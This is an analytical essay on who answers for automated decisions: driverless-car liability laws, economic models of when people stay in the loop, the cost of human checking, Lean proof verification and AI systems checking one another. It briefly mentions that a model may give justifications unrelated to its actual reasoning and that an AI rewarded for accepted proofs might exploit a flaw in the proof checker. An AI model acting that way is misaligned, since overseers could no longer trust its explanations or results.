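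Governments have made vaguer commitments about weapons. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Either phrase could describe an officer who approves each strike or one who launches a weapon in the morning and lets it choose targets all day. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven's conditions would at least require that someone could identify the officer who would answer for a strike on a hospital.

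### Laws that make a company answer

Lawmakers have gone further with driverless cars in moving responsibility from people to companies. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, each authorised self-driving car must have a company behind it that answers for how it drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding. She must still take over if the car gives her a valid signal to do so, and she remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator takes on further duties. The government has aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

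This should stop the person in the driver's seat from becoming a moral crumple zone, at least until the car signals them to take over. The protection would not have helped Vasquez, because it covers only cars that regulators have authorised as safe enough to drive themselves, and hers was a prototype that needed her supervision.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires each car to have a human technical supervisor, but gives her a narrow job. She can switch off the driving system remotely and approve manoeuvres that the car proposes, but she does not have to watch it all the time. The car's keeper, usually the company that runs it, is liable for injuries even if nobody was careless, so an injured pedestrian can claim from the keeper without showing that the supervisor did anything wrong. The keeper must also have insurance that covers the supervisor.

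Until July 2026, a California police officer who saw a driverless car make an illegal turn had no driver to ticket. Officers can now issue a notice to the manufacturer, which must forward it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice does not itself impose a fine, but an ordinary traffic fine would matter little to a company with thousands of cars. The department's power to restrict a company's permit matters much more, as Waymo found when it lost access to the state's freeways in November.

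### Payment, explanation and apology

People who want someone to answer for a machine's decision may be asking for different things. If a driverless car breaks a cyclist's leg, she needs money for her treatment and lost wages. A man whose bank refuses him a loan may mainly want to know why, and a family that has lost someone may want an apology. The table compares what five arrangements offer when nobody approves each decision in advance.

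| | Payment | Explanation | Apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Yes, without proof of carelessness | Little | No |
| Insurance | Yes, often quickly | Little | No |
| Audit | Not directly | Of patterns, often too late for one victim | No |
| Appeal to a human | Can restore what a wrong decision took away | Yes, if the reviewer knows the reasons | Possibly |
| Named responsible officer | Not directly | Of how the company set up and ran the system | Yes, for the company |

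Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm its machine causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. This solves much of the practical problem in Matthias's gap, because the cyclist can be compensated without proving that anyone was at fault. It also gives the company a reason to make its cars safer. But the cyclist still has to show that the car caused her injury, and a company that must pay for every accident its machine causes may hold back a machine that would prevent more accidents than it causes.

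A refused loan fits this model poorly because the applicant would have to show that the bank should have lent to him and work out what the refusal cost. In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive covers software in products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Makers of defective products must pay for harms such as injury and damaged property, even without proof of carelessness, so the directive would help the cyclist but not the applicant. The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made some claims based on carelessness easier to prove, but later withdrew it, as Medsker and Virmani note.

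Insurance matters because a right to payment is worth little against a company that has gone bankrupt. Under a British law of 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim first and then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The victim does not have to wait while the carmaker and its software supplier argue about who was at fault. Insurers can also charge more for riskier systems, which puts pressure on the companies that run them to make them safer. But insurers have little reason to explain an accident to the victim, and if they settle the claim, a court may never examine what happened.

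An audit can reveal a pattern that no single victim could. Each patient whom an insurer refused saw only their own refusal, but an inspector with the records of 19 insurers found that they reversed nearly all the refusals that patients appealed. An audit usually comes too late to help the patients whose cases it covers, but its findings can help later patients win theirs.

Appeals give people a hearing, and the American figures show that they can correct many errors but that few people appeal. Those who are ill or short of money may be least able to, and the complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that some patients who won their appeals received another refusal. An insurer could send every refusal to a second reviewer without waiting for an appeal, but that would restore much of the human work that automation was supposed to save.

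A human reviewer doesn't guarantee an explanation either. When Dale Tetzloff, a patient in the Minnesota case, asked why the companies had refused him, they said the reason was confidential, according to the complaint quoted in the AI Incident Database. He and his wife spent $70,000 on his care. Both companies had people he could ask, but he needed a right to the information. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice gave people something closer to that right in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit-rating company. A phone company had turned down a customer because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how her data had been used, and that a mathematical formula alone would not be enough. A machine could give such an account, but somebody would have to check that its stated reasons were the real ones.

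A named officer answers for the system as a whole. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gives American chief executives a similar duty by requiring them to certify their companies' accounts. They do not check every entry, but they can go to prison for knowingly certifying false accounts. A bank could name a director who had to approve the lending software, know its error rate and stop it if something went wrong. Unlike the clerk, she could change the software. If the bank instead gave the title to a junior manager with no budget and no power to switch the software off, he would, like the clerk, take the blame for failures he could not prevent.

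An apology is the hardest of the three to get from an automated system. Software can print the word "sorry" on a million letters, but doing so has no consequences for the software and commits nobody to behaving differently. The officer can admit that the bank was wrong, promise to change what it does, and be ashamed if it happens again. The clerk may be just as sorry, but she would be apologising for a decision she did not really make and cannot prevent next time.

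Some victims want to hear from the person who harmed them, but if a machine drove the car, there is no such person. Putting somebody in the seat to take the blame would not give these victims what they want. People hurt by human drivers often get no apology either, because insurers and lawyers tell drivers not to admit fault. A company that has already accepted that it must pay has less to lose by apologising, so some victims may find it easier to get an apology from an executive than from a driver.

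## When does it pay to keep a person in part of the work?

If a bank's directors already answer for its lending software, the bank does not need a clerk to take the blame for refusals. If no law or customer requires a clerk either, the bank can decide on cost alone whether to keep paying one to read the refusal letters. It pays to keep the clerk if the review prevents losses greater than the cost of the clerk's time.

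The average loss the reviewer prevents per case is the error rate, times the share of errors she catches, times the cost of an error. Suppose the software gets 1 per cent of cases wrong, she catches 60 per cent of the errors, and each error costs the bank $1,000. In 10,000 cases she catches 60 of the 100 errors and saves $60,000, or $6 a case. If her review costs $5 a case, it just pays. If the software improves and gets only 0.1 per cent of cases wrong, she catches six of the ten errors in 10,000 cases, and her review saves 60 cents a case. A $5 review then pays only where an error would cost more than about $8,300, so the bank might stop checking car loans and go on checking mortgages.

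This rule overstates the clerk's value because it leaves out the correct decisions she overturns. If she wrongly changes one in 1,000, and those mistakes also cost $1,000 each, she costs the bank about $1 a case, which is more than her review of the better software is worth.

The bank can improve these figures by choosing which cases the clerk reviews. Suppose the better software could pick out 500 of the 10,000 cases, and those 500 contained eight of its ten errors. Reviewing them would cost $2,500 and save $4,800 on average, while reviewing everything would cost $50,000 and save $6,000. But the software has to identify the cases it is likely to get wrong, and the clerk has to do better than the software on those cases, which the people in the experiment by Xu and colleagues barely managed.

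Her attention is also limited. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) assume that the more kinds of decision a person monitors, the worse she becomes at judging each one. It then makes sense for her to leave low-stakes decisions entirely to the machine, even some she would have improved, and keep her attention for the rest. A clerk who accepts the machine's decision on every small loan may therefore be using her attention well, although to an observer she looks just like a clerk with automation bias.

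Under this rule, the checker doesn't have to be a person. If a second program caught nine in ten of the errors for a few cents, it would cut a 1 per cent error rate to 0.1 per cent before the clerk saw anything, and the value of her review would fall from $6 to 60 cents. The rule would still hold under general AI, but applying it would often mean choosing a machine checker. That would depend partly on whether checking gets cheaper as fast as the work itself.

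### Prediction and judgement

Somebody has to supply the $1,000 in this calculation, and Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb think this is a job for people. Their chapter *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019) splits a decision into prediction and judgement. Prediction means using information you have to produce information you don't have, such as the probability that a card payment is fraudulent. Judgement means working out the payoff of each possible action in each possible situation. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, but it covers much of what people mean when they say a decision calls for judgement.

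In the card example, a bank that is unsure whether a payment is fraudulent needs to know how bad it would be to approve a fraudulent payment or refuse an honest one. Suppose the software puts the chance of fraud at 10 per cent, and approving a fraudulent payment would cost $500. Approving then costs $50 on average. If refusing an honest customer costs $20 in goodwill, refusing costs only $18 on average, and the bank should refuse. If she would move her account, at a cost of $100, refusing costs $90 on average, and the bank should approve. The prediction is the same in both cases, but the right decision depends on the judgement of how much a wrong refusal would cost.

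The 2018 paper shows that better prediction makes some kinds of judgement more valuable and others less. Suppose a bank refuses loans unless it has a good reason to lend. While its software is poor, only good news can change a refusal, so the clerk is most useful when she spots a hidden advantage, such as a valuable contract the applicant is about to win. Once the software can identify people who will repay, the bank lends to them by default. The clerk is then most useful when she spots a hidden drawback, and her talent for finding overlooked applicants is worth less than before.

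In both works, the economists assume rather than show that people keep the job of judgement. The 2019 chapter's reason is that, beyond some rudimentary experiments, an AI had no way to work out what people value. That was reasonable at the time, but it depends on the state of the technology, and the 2018 paper already raises the possibility that AI will learn to predict human judgement.

Whether a person must still supply the judgement then depends on where the payoffs can be found. Some are in the bank's own records. If customers tend to close their accounts after a wrongful refusal, software can estimate the cost of refusing them, and judgement becomes another prediction. Other payoffs depend only on what somebody wants. The 2019 chapter quotes a scan report that gives a 66.6 per cent chance that a mass in a patient's liver is benign and a 33.3 per cent chance that it is malignant. Whether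 to operate depends partly on how the patient weighs the operation against the danger of missing a cancer. The patient, who does not work at the hospital, must still supply that judgement, but a machine could ask him for it. Similarly, the bank's directors could decide how generous to be to people who had nursed a parent, without paying a clerk to read every file.

*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) calls this skill payoff judgement and adds a second kind, opportunity judgement, the ability to notice that something could be improved. The paper accepts that generative AI provides aspects of both. But it argues that better tools may make full automation less likely, because a fully automated process needs somebody to specify the judgement in advance, and judgement becomes more valuable as the tools improve.

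In their model, a designer improving a product finds another possible improvement at each stage with probability γ and stops when she fails to find one. On average, she makes γ/(1 − γ) improvements. A designer with a γ of 0.8 makes four, while an automated process that follows fixed instructions and has a γ of 0.5 makes one. If each improvement is worth $100, replacing her with the automated process loses $300. If a better tool makes each improvement worth $200, the loss rises to $600.

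All of this loss comes from the gap between 0.8 and 0.5. A machine that noticed opportunities as well as she did would close the gap, and the quality of the tool would no longer be a reason to keep her. Present systems can already do some of this. Claude, for example, failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but recognised that it had found a bound worth publishing. The argument for keeping her depends on machines being worse than people at noticing what to do next, so it fails under general AI.

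### Why the last task can stay human for a long time

Most jobs combine several tasks, and a machine that takes over one frees time for the others. If software reads the loan files, the clerk can spend longer on the phone with applicants. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) work out what happens when the quality of each task affects the value of all the rest. The economist Michael Kremer used the term "O-ring" in 1993 for production in which one bad part can ruin the whole, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

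In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, aleximas describes a model in which the qualities of a job's tasks multiply, so a job with one worthless task is worth nothing. The worker has a fixed number of hours, and the quality of each task she does is proportional to the time she spends on it. The firm can instead rent a machine that does a task at a fixed quality.

Suppose a job has three tasks, the worker has three hours, and output is the product of the quality of each task. The quality of her work on a task equals the hours she gives it, the machine's quality on any task is *m*, and the machine costs nothing. Working alone, she gives each task an hour and produces 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If the machine takes one task, she spends an hour and a half on each of the others, and output is *m* × 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25*m*, which is more than 1 once *m* passes 0.44. If the machine takes two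 tasks, she spends all three hours on the last one and output is 3*m*², which is more than 2.25*m* once *m* passes 0.75. If the machine does everything, output is *m*³, which is more than 3*m*² only once *m* passes 3.

| Machine quality (*m*) | No tasks automated | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | **1** | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 1 | **1.35** | 1.08 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.25 | **3** | 1 |
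| 2 | 1 | 4.5 | **12** | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 48 | **64** |

The firm gives the machine its first task when the machine is less than half as good at it as she was, because the time she gains is worth more than the quality the firm loses. She still keeps her job when the machine does every task twice as well as she originally did, because she can reach a quality of 3 on a single task by giving it all her time. As *m* rises from 0.75 to 3, her duties do not change and output grows from about 1.7 to 27, after which her job ends. One reader of the article by aleximas concluded that office workers would likewise become "more and more valuable" until suddenly they were not.

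When machines cost money, a firm can also find it best to automate several tasks together. If renting a machine for one task costs as much as two units of output, automating one task alone is never the best choice. The firm automates nothing until *m* reaches about 1.29, then automates two tasks at once. Gans and Goldfarb highlight this bundled adoption, which can make a firm look uninterested in automation until shortly before it reorganises its work.

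The worker stays in the job for so long because of two assumptions. One is that her work keeps improving however much time she gives it. If her work on a task stopped improving after an hour and a half, the machine would take both of her remaining tasks as soon as *m* passed 1.5. A clerk who telephones an applicant for three hours is unlikely to learn three times as much as in one hour.

The other assumption is that the firm can sell the extra output. If its customers want no more than she produced before, the machine can replace her when *m* reaches 1, because it then produces that amount by itself and the firm saves her wage. Even if customers want more, they may not want enough to keep everyone employed. When *m* is 2, one worker produces as much as 12 did before. If sales only triple, three in four workers lose their jobs, although the model still has a person in every job.

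Firms also have a particular reason to automate a worker's last remaining task. Aleximas compares two companies that could each spend $10 million to automate one task. At the first company, the worker has 19 other tasks that only she can do, so the company must keep paying her. At the second, the worker has no other tasks, so automating this one saves her whole wage. People with few core tasks, such as long-haul truck drivers, may therefore be more likely to lose their jobs than management consultants, even though AI can help with more of a consultant's tasks.

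Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, gives more hopeful examples, such as a radiologist who no longer has to sort routine scans and can spend longer on difficult diagnoses. He adds that the effect on her pay becomes harder to predict once full automation is a credible prospect. In his model, a person keeps the last task only if the machine is worse at it than someone who does nothing else. A general AI that met the higher definitions of the term would be at least as good, so a person would not keep that task in the model.

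### The cost of near-perfect accuracy

Unlike in that example, firms usually have to pay for better machines, and the last few percentage points of accuracy tend to cost the most. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this often makes it cheapest to automate part of a task and leave the rest to a person. AI systems improve predictably as developers add data, computing power and model size, but each addition helps less than the one before. A firm saves the most by stopping when the next improvement would cost more than the wages it would save.

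To find that point, Li and colleagues needed to know how much human time a half-good system saves. They treat a task as a matter of reducing uncertainty, which they measure as entropy, a quantity that is larger when there are more possible answers and they are more evenly likely. If *H*<sub>task</sub> is the uncertainty at the start, *H*<sub>AI</sub> is what remains after the AI has done its part, and *H*<sub>req</sub> is what remains when a person has done the job to the usual standard, then the share of labour saved is

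(*H*<sub>task</sub> − *H*<sub>AI</sub>) / (*H*<sub>task</sub> − *H*<sub>req</sub>).

Suppose an inspector sorts parts into sound and faulty. Her uncertainty about each part starts at 0.69, and she normally reduces it to 0.09. A program that reduces it to 0.24 achieves 0.45 of the required 0.60 reduction. If her working time is proportional to the uncertainty she has to remove, the program saves three quarters of it. Psychologists have found such a relation when people choose between options in a laboratory, but it may not hold for an inspector who has to look at the whole part again before she trusts the program.

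Li and colleagues then trained an image-recognition model in 80 different set-ups to see how performance depended on what went into it. For a task with two possible answers, a small system would save 80 per cent of the labour, and one with four times the data, five times the training steps and a model 20 times the size would save 91 per cent. For a task with 500 possible answers, the same increase would raise the saving from 35 to 75 per cent.

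They applied these results to 420 visual tasks in the American economy, using a late-2023 survey of 3,778 people who knew the occupations. If each firm had to build its own system, it would be worth automating about 11 per cent of the work that computer vision could technically do, measured by pay, with 8.4 per cent coming from partial automation and 2.4 per cent from full automation. The figure is not a share of all jobs or wages, and it excludes writing, programming and other work that language models do. More than 99.99 per cent of firms would automate nothing, because they are too small to recover the cost of building a system.

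The result reverses when firms share a system. If one supplier served the whole economy, it would be worth automating 99.6 per cent of the same work at least partly, and 95.8 per cent would be fully automated. Sharing only within narrowly defined industries would make 96.7 per cent worth automating at least partly. Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the long-run outcome. Their figures support this for firms that build their own systems, but hardly at all for firms that buy from a common supplier, as most companies now do.

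People would still do some visual work even if firms across an industry shared an AI system. In the model, these firms would automate nearly all of an airport security screener's visual work, where a program usually has to choose between 15 or fewer categories. They would automate less than half of the visual work of zoologists, who may have to tell apart more than 250 species, and none of it completely. These estimates leave out the cost of reorganising a workplace, which would slow automation, and the benefit of AI being more accurate than people, which would speed it up.

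General AI would weaken the argument by shrinking the cost that makes partial automation attractive, since one system could serve every firm and would need little or no extra training for each task. Li and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that very large models would easily automate tasks of reasonable complexity in full. They left such models out because most industrial tasks do not need them, but a firm that already pays for a general system can use it on simple tasks too. Partial automation would then remain cheapest only where running the system cost more than the person's time.

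### Chains of automated steps

Li and colleagues treat each task separately, but the output of one step of a job is often the input to the next. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects where a firm puts its people. A data scientist, for example, might define a business question, fetch the data, analyse it, draft a report and present the findings. If AI does the three middle steps, she can check just the report. Demirer and colleagues call such a run of steps a chain. Fetching and analysis count as automated because nobody reviews them, while drafting counts as augmented because she checks the result.

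A person checks a chain of steps only once, however long it is, so adding a step doesn't add to her checking time. But every step has to go right. If each attempt takes her time *t* to request and check, and the steps succeed with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, her expected time is *t* divided by the product of those probabilities.

This can make it sensible to give AI a step that a person does better. Suppose a job has three steps and each check takes an hour. AI always gets the first and third steps right, but gets the second right only four times in five. A person can do the second step by hand in an hour, while using AI for it would take her 1.25 hours on average. Considered alone, the step should go to her. But doing it herself splits up AI's work, so she also has to spend an hour checking the first step and an hour checking the third, for a total of three hours. If AI does all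 three steps in a chain, she checks only the final result, which takes 1.25 hours on average.

Demirer and colleagues assume that she recognises every failure and tries again. If she instead caught 60 per cent of them, like the bank's clerk, one in 11 of the results she accepted would be wrong. The chain would save her nearly two hours a job, so it would be worth using only if an error cost less than she earns in about 20 hours. Firms that follow the model without allowing for missed failures will make their chains too long where mistakes are expensive.

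AI also saves more time when the steps it can do come one after another. Suppose a job has ten steps that each take a person five hours. AI does the five steps that are easy for it perfectly and nearly always fails at the other five, and each check of its work takes an hour. By hand, the job takes 50 hours. If easy and hard steps alternate, using AI on the easy ones cuts this to 30 hours, because each easy step needs its own check. If the easy steps come together, one check covers them all and the job takes 26 hours. Demirer and colleagues suggest that lecturing will therefore be easier to partly automate than tutoring, because a lecturer prepares in one block while a tutor keeps stopping to find out what the student has understood.

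They compared these predictions with records of how people use Anthropic's AI across many occupations. As predicted, the steps done by AI tended to be next to each other. People used AI for fewer of the steps suitable for it in occupations where those steps were more scattered. When similar steps appeared in different occupations, AI was more likely to do them where it also did the neighbouring steps. A language model supplied the order of the steps in each occupation, so the test depends on how well that order matches the way people work. The pattern could also have other explanations. For example, people who have opened a chatbot for one step may keep using it for the next.

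As in the O-ring model, steady progress in AI can bring sudden change. In one example, a skilled specialist does a short, difficult step and a less skilled worker does a long, easy one. Demirer and colleagues measure the quality of AI by its chance of completing a step of standard difficulty. As this chance rises from 0.25 to 0.77, the less skilled worker's use of AI becomes more profitable, the specialist works as before, and the cost of the job falls gradually from 18 to about 12.5. Just above 0.77, it becomes cheaper to put both steps in one chain under the less skilled worker, so the firm no longer needs the specialist. The cost then falls quickly, reaching 2 when the AI never fails.

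That remaining cost of 2 pays a person to check a machine that makes no mistakes. Demirer and colleagues define a chain as ending with a step that somebody reviews, so every job in their model includes a person, however good the AI becomes. They acknowledge in passing that this need not be true of real jobs, since they expect that AI tutors might eventually work alone from start to finish. By the rule for the bank's clerk, the value of a check falls to zero as the error rate does, so a firm with a perfect machine would stop paying for the last check too, unless a law or a customer required it.

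## Can human checking keep up with machine output?

AI systems that make mistakes need checking, but they can produce work much faster than people can read it. A supervisor who can easily judge one AI agent's work may be unable to judge the work of a hundred agents running at once. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that as machine labour becomes cheap, growth will depend on how much of its output people can verify.

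### Two costs and the gap between them

The model compares two costs for every task. A firm automates a task when the cost of having a machine do it falls below the wage of a person who could do it. The task is verifiable when the cost of having a person check the result stays below the most that the user will pay for a check. Growth in computing power and recorded knowledge lowers the cost of automating. The cost of verifying is

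*w* × *t* / *S*,

where *w* is the checker's wage, *t* is the time before anyone can tell whether the result was right, and *S* is the checker's experience.

The time *t* may be milliseconds for a program that fails to compile and years for a venture capital investment. Catalini and colleagues count all those years, even though the checker does not work throughout them, because somebody has to answer for the result until the outcome is clear. Experience lowers the cost of checking because an expert can often foresee how a case will turn out. Suppose a check costs $600 with a novice and $300 with a checker who has twice the experience and earns the same wage. If the user will pay at most $400, the task is verifiable only while the firm can find the experienced checker.

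The two comparisons divide tasks into four zones.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: translating a program that has thorough tests | Runaway risk zone: writing a company's ten-year strategy |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone: cleaning the back seat of a robotaxi | Pure tacit zone: making peace between two hostile communities |

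Tests can check a translated program in minutes, and anyone can see whether a seat is clean, but a bad strategy can look excellent for years. Catalini and colleagues worry most about work that is this hard to check, because a machine can produce a plausible version very cheaply and competition pushes firms to use it unchecked.

Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that people can afford to verify. Suppose that out of ten tasks, seven are cheap to automate, six are affordable to verify, and four are both. The gap is only 10 percentage points, but three tasks are cheap to automate and too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the danger comes from tasks like these rather than from the gap itself. If general AI made all ten tasks cheap to automate and people could still afford to verify only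 six, the gap would grow to 40 points, and machines would be doing four tasks that nobody could afford to verify.

The model also assumes that machine work adds to useful output only if it is verifiable. This assumption is too strict. Nobody checks each turn a Waymo makes, but it still gets passengers to their destinations. Crash records show how safely the cars drive on average, which is enough for many purposes.

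### Fewer juniors, and experts who train their replacements

Human checking could also get worse. Bainbridge's operators lost their skills, but a trainee at a bank whose software handles all the routine files never gains them. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop. In the simplest version of their model, practice adds to the stock of human experience, and a fixed share of the stock disappears each year. If practice falls by 80 per cent and stays there, experience eventually falls by the same proportion. If a tenth of the stock disappears each year, half of that fall takes about seven years, so firms could stop training juniors long before they noticed a shortage of checkers.

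The evidence on hiring fits this account but does not prove it. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others that found falling demand for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI. Firms may be giving beginners' work to machines, or they may be hiring fewer beginners for other reasons, such as higher interest rates. Even if machines are the cause, that does not show that there will be too few good checkers in ten years.

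If students expected AI to take junior programming work, fewer might choose computer science, and firms would later have fewer people to train to check its output. Falling enrolment alone would not prove that AI was the cause, since students might also be responding to pay, fees or visa rules.

Firms could replace some of the lost practice with simulations, as airlines do for pilots. Catalini and colleagues expect AI to make good simulations much cheaper. But they think simulations can only help so much, because a machine can learn any task that people can simulate perfectly.

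The forecast also depends on wages. In an extension of the model, experts' wages rise faster than their efficiency. If the experienced checker in the example earned three times the novice's wage, her check would cost $900 instead of $300, more than the novice's $600. Taken literally, the extension implies that losing experienced people would make checking cheaper, which contradicts the main model. The two versions fit together better if experts earn more because they are scarce. Losing some of them would then make checks slower and the remaining experts more expensive.

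Existing experts have a different problem, which Catalini and colleagues call the codifier's curse. Each time the bank's clerk corrects a refusal letter, she gives the bank an example it can use to train the software. Eventually the software can write the letters correctly without her. She gains little by refusing to do the work, because someone else with similar knowledge will do it for the same pay.

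The codifier's curse seems to threaten the clerk's income more than the quality of the bank's decisions. Her corrections should make the software's mistakes rarer, and the bank could also use those corrections to train a program that looks for mistakes. Whether the bank can trust that program depends on whether it misses the same things as the software it checks.

### Does reviewing an analysis mean doing it again?

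Even having many experts would help little if checking a machine's work took as long as doing it. Relins and Birks (2026) made this argument about British policing in July, in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*. A narrow tool gives an officer a score, such as the chance that someone will reoffend, and she adds what she knows about the case. A general-purpose system gives her the whole analysis. To find a mistake in it, she must already know the right analysis or work it out herself, and once she has worked it out, she no longer needs the machine's version. Relins and Birks conclude that police forces cannot get the full time savings and still have meaningful human review.

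Suppose a system summarises 40 witness statements and leaves out the one that places the suspect in another town. Every sentence in the summary may still be true, so an officer can discover the omission only by reading the statements, which is the work the system was supposed to save her. The system's explanation of its reasoning may not help. Relins and Birks point out that a model can write a convincing justification that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

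They are right about omissions, but their conclusion is too sweeping. If reading the statements takes four hours and writing the summary takes two, an officer who rereads everything still saves up to two hours. If each claim in the summary links to the statement it came from, she can quickly find invented claims, though not missing ones. Some answers are also much easier to check than to find. Finding by hand the two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while, but checking that 89 and 97 do takes about a minute.

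Relins and Birks want police forces to stop using general-purpose AI in operations until researchers have developed ways to evaluate it for particular police tasks. That condition would be reasonable for summaries that affect whether somebody goes to prison, but excessive for a tool whose output an officer can check at a glance.

### Proofs that software can check

Mathematics is the strongest example of work that can be checked in less time than it takes to do. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is, roughly, a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple ones, much as whole numbers break down into primes, and the classification lists every finite simple group. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills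 roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that took 24 days to rewrite the theorem's proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check every step. The result has about 43.1 million lines, which would take a person more than 16 months to read at one line a second without sleeping.

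Nobody has to check each step by hand, because a small program at the core of Lean, called the kernel, checks that it follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The agents can make any number of mistakes while looking for a proof, since the kernel rejects steps that do not follow. The project that Cureton and colleagues describe in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* also exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published work, apart from many minor slips. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which they used a different route.

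The kernel guarantees that the theorem follows from the definitions, as both are written in Lean. It cannot check whether those definitions mean what mathematicians intend. If somebody accidentally defined "simple group" so that no group qualified, any statement about all simple groups would be trivially true, and the kernel would accept a proof of it. People therefore have to confirm that Lean's definition of a simple group is the usual one and that the theorem lists the right finite simple groups. These are the cyclic groups with a prime number of elements, the alternating groups on five or more symbols, the 16 infinite families known as groups of Lie type, and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups, that fit into no family. People also have to check the definitions of the families, since one that was too broad could let in groups that do not belong. This takes expertise, but far less time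 than reading the proof.

People also have to make sure that the software checked what it seemed to check. In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard warns that AI-written Lean code needs further tests. Lean has had a bug that undermined its guarantee, and an AI rewarded for getting proofs accepted might exploit another. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* lists Buzzard's four questions: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean.

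The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with Claude in November 2026, passed all four. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean. According to Xataka, the statement used a one-line definition that someone else had already added to Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib ran several independent checkers on the proof, including two that have themselves been proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. The organisations certified it within about a day.

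People can confirm a result in this way without understanding why it is true. OpenAI's model proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether a theory that physicists rely on has a sound mathematical basis. Five outside physicists checked that the Lean version matched the problem. The model also wrote a 1,147-page proof in ordinary language, which the physicists said they "do not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

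Mathematicians do not always use the checks they have. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and only about 45 per cent came with any Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. Buzzard writes that nobody has yet systematically tested the code that was released.

Engineers use the same approach, which they call formal verification, to confirm that chip designs work. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that French researchers have used it to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits. The lecture slides *ai math formalization* also list flight control, cryptography, compilers and operating systems as uses. In all of these fields, people can state exactly what the product should do, and mistakes are serious enough to justify the effort.

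Formal verification can check less of the work when facts or values are in dispute. It could establish that benefits software applies the official formula correctly, but not that a claimant told the truth about who lives in her house. It could also prove that the bank's software followed the lending policy on every file, but not that a payslip was genuine or that the policy was fair to people who had been caring for a parent.

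Ordinary software tests are weaker than proofs because they cover only the cases somebody thought to include. The Rust version of Bun passed its entire test suite and still had 19 regressions.

### Can AI check AI?

Where nobody can write an exact specification, a firm can have one AI system judge another's work. Catalini and colleagues expect this to become very cheap and think it will give firms false confidence. Two systems with similar designs and training may have the same blind spots, so whatever led the first to invent a fact may also lead the checker to accept it as plausible. In Catalini and colleagues' model, relying on AI checkers greatly increases how fast systems drift away from what people want, though they assume the size of this effect rather than measure it.

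Shared blind spots matter even if the effect is much smaller. Suppose the bank's software makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 cases, and an AI checker catches nine in ten. Ten mistakes remain, and a second, equally good checker with unrelated blind spots would leave one. But if half of the original mistakes come from a blind spot that the software and both checkers share, and the checkers catch nine in ten of the others, the first checker leaves 55 mistakes and the second still leaves about 50. More checkers with the same blind spot would catch almost none of the rest.

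A clerk who caught half of the software's 100 mistakes would also leave 50, and she would cost far more. An AI checker with a serious blind spot may therefore still be a good substitute for a person. If the clerk reviewed the cases after the first AI checker and caught half of the 55 remaining mistakes, about 28 would be left. She would help most by catching mistakes that the machines share, if she did not make them too and rarely overturned correct decisions.

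Experience with coding agents suggests that AI checking can work well but still miss some problems. In the test Hyrax described, an automatic classifier blocked far more of the dangerous commands than people did, but not all of them. On the Bun project, two copies of Claude reviewed each translated file but did not prevent all regressions. Neither result shows how many of the remaining mistakes came from shared blind spots. A firm could estimate this by having people independently examine a sample of cases where both systems agreed.

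It also helps to give the checker different information or a different method. A program that calls an employer to confirm a payslip doesn't depend on whether the payslip looks convincing. Lean's kernel is the extreme case. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that AI models are statistical, while the kernel applies logical rules literally. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

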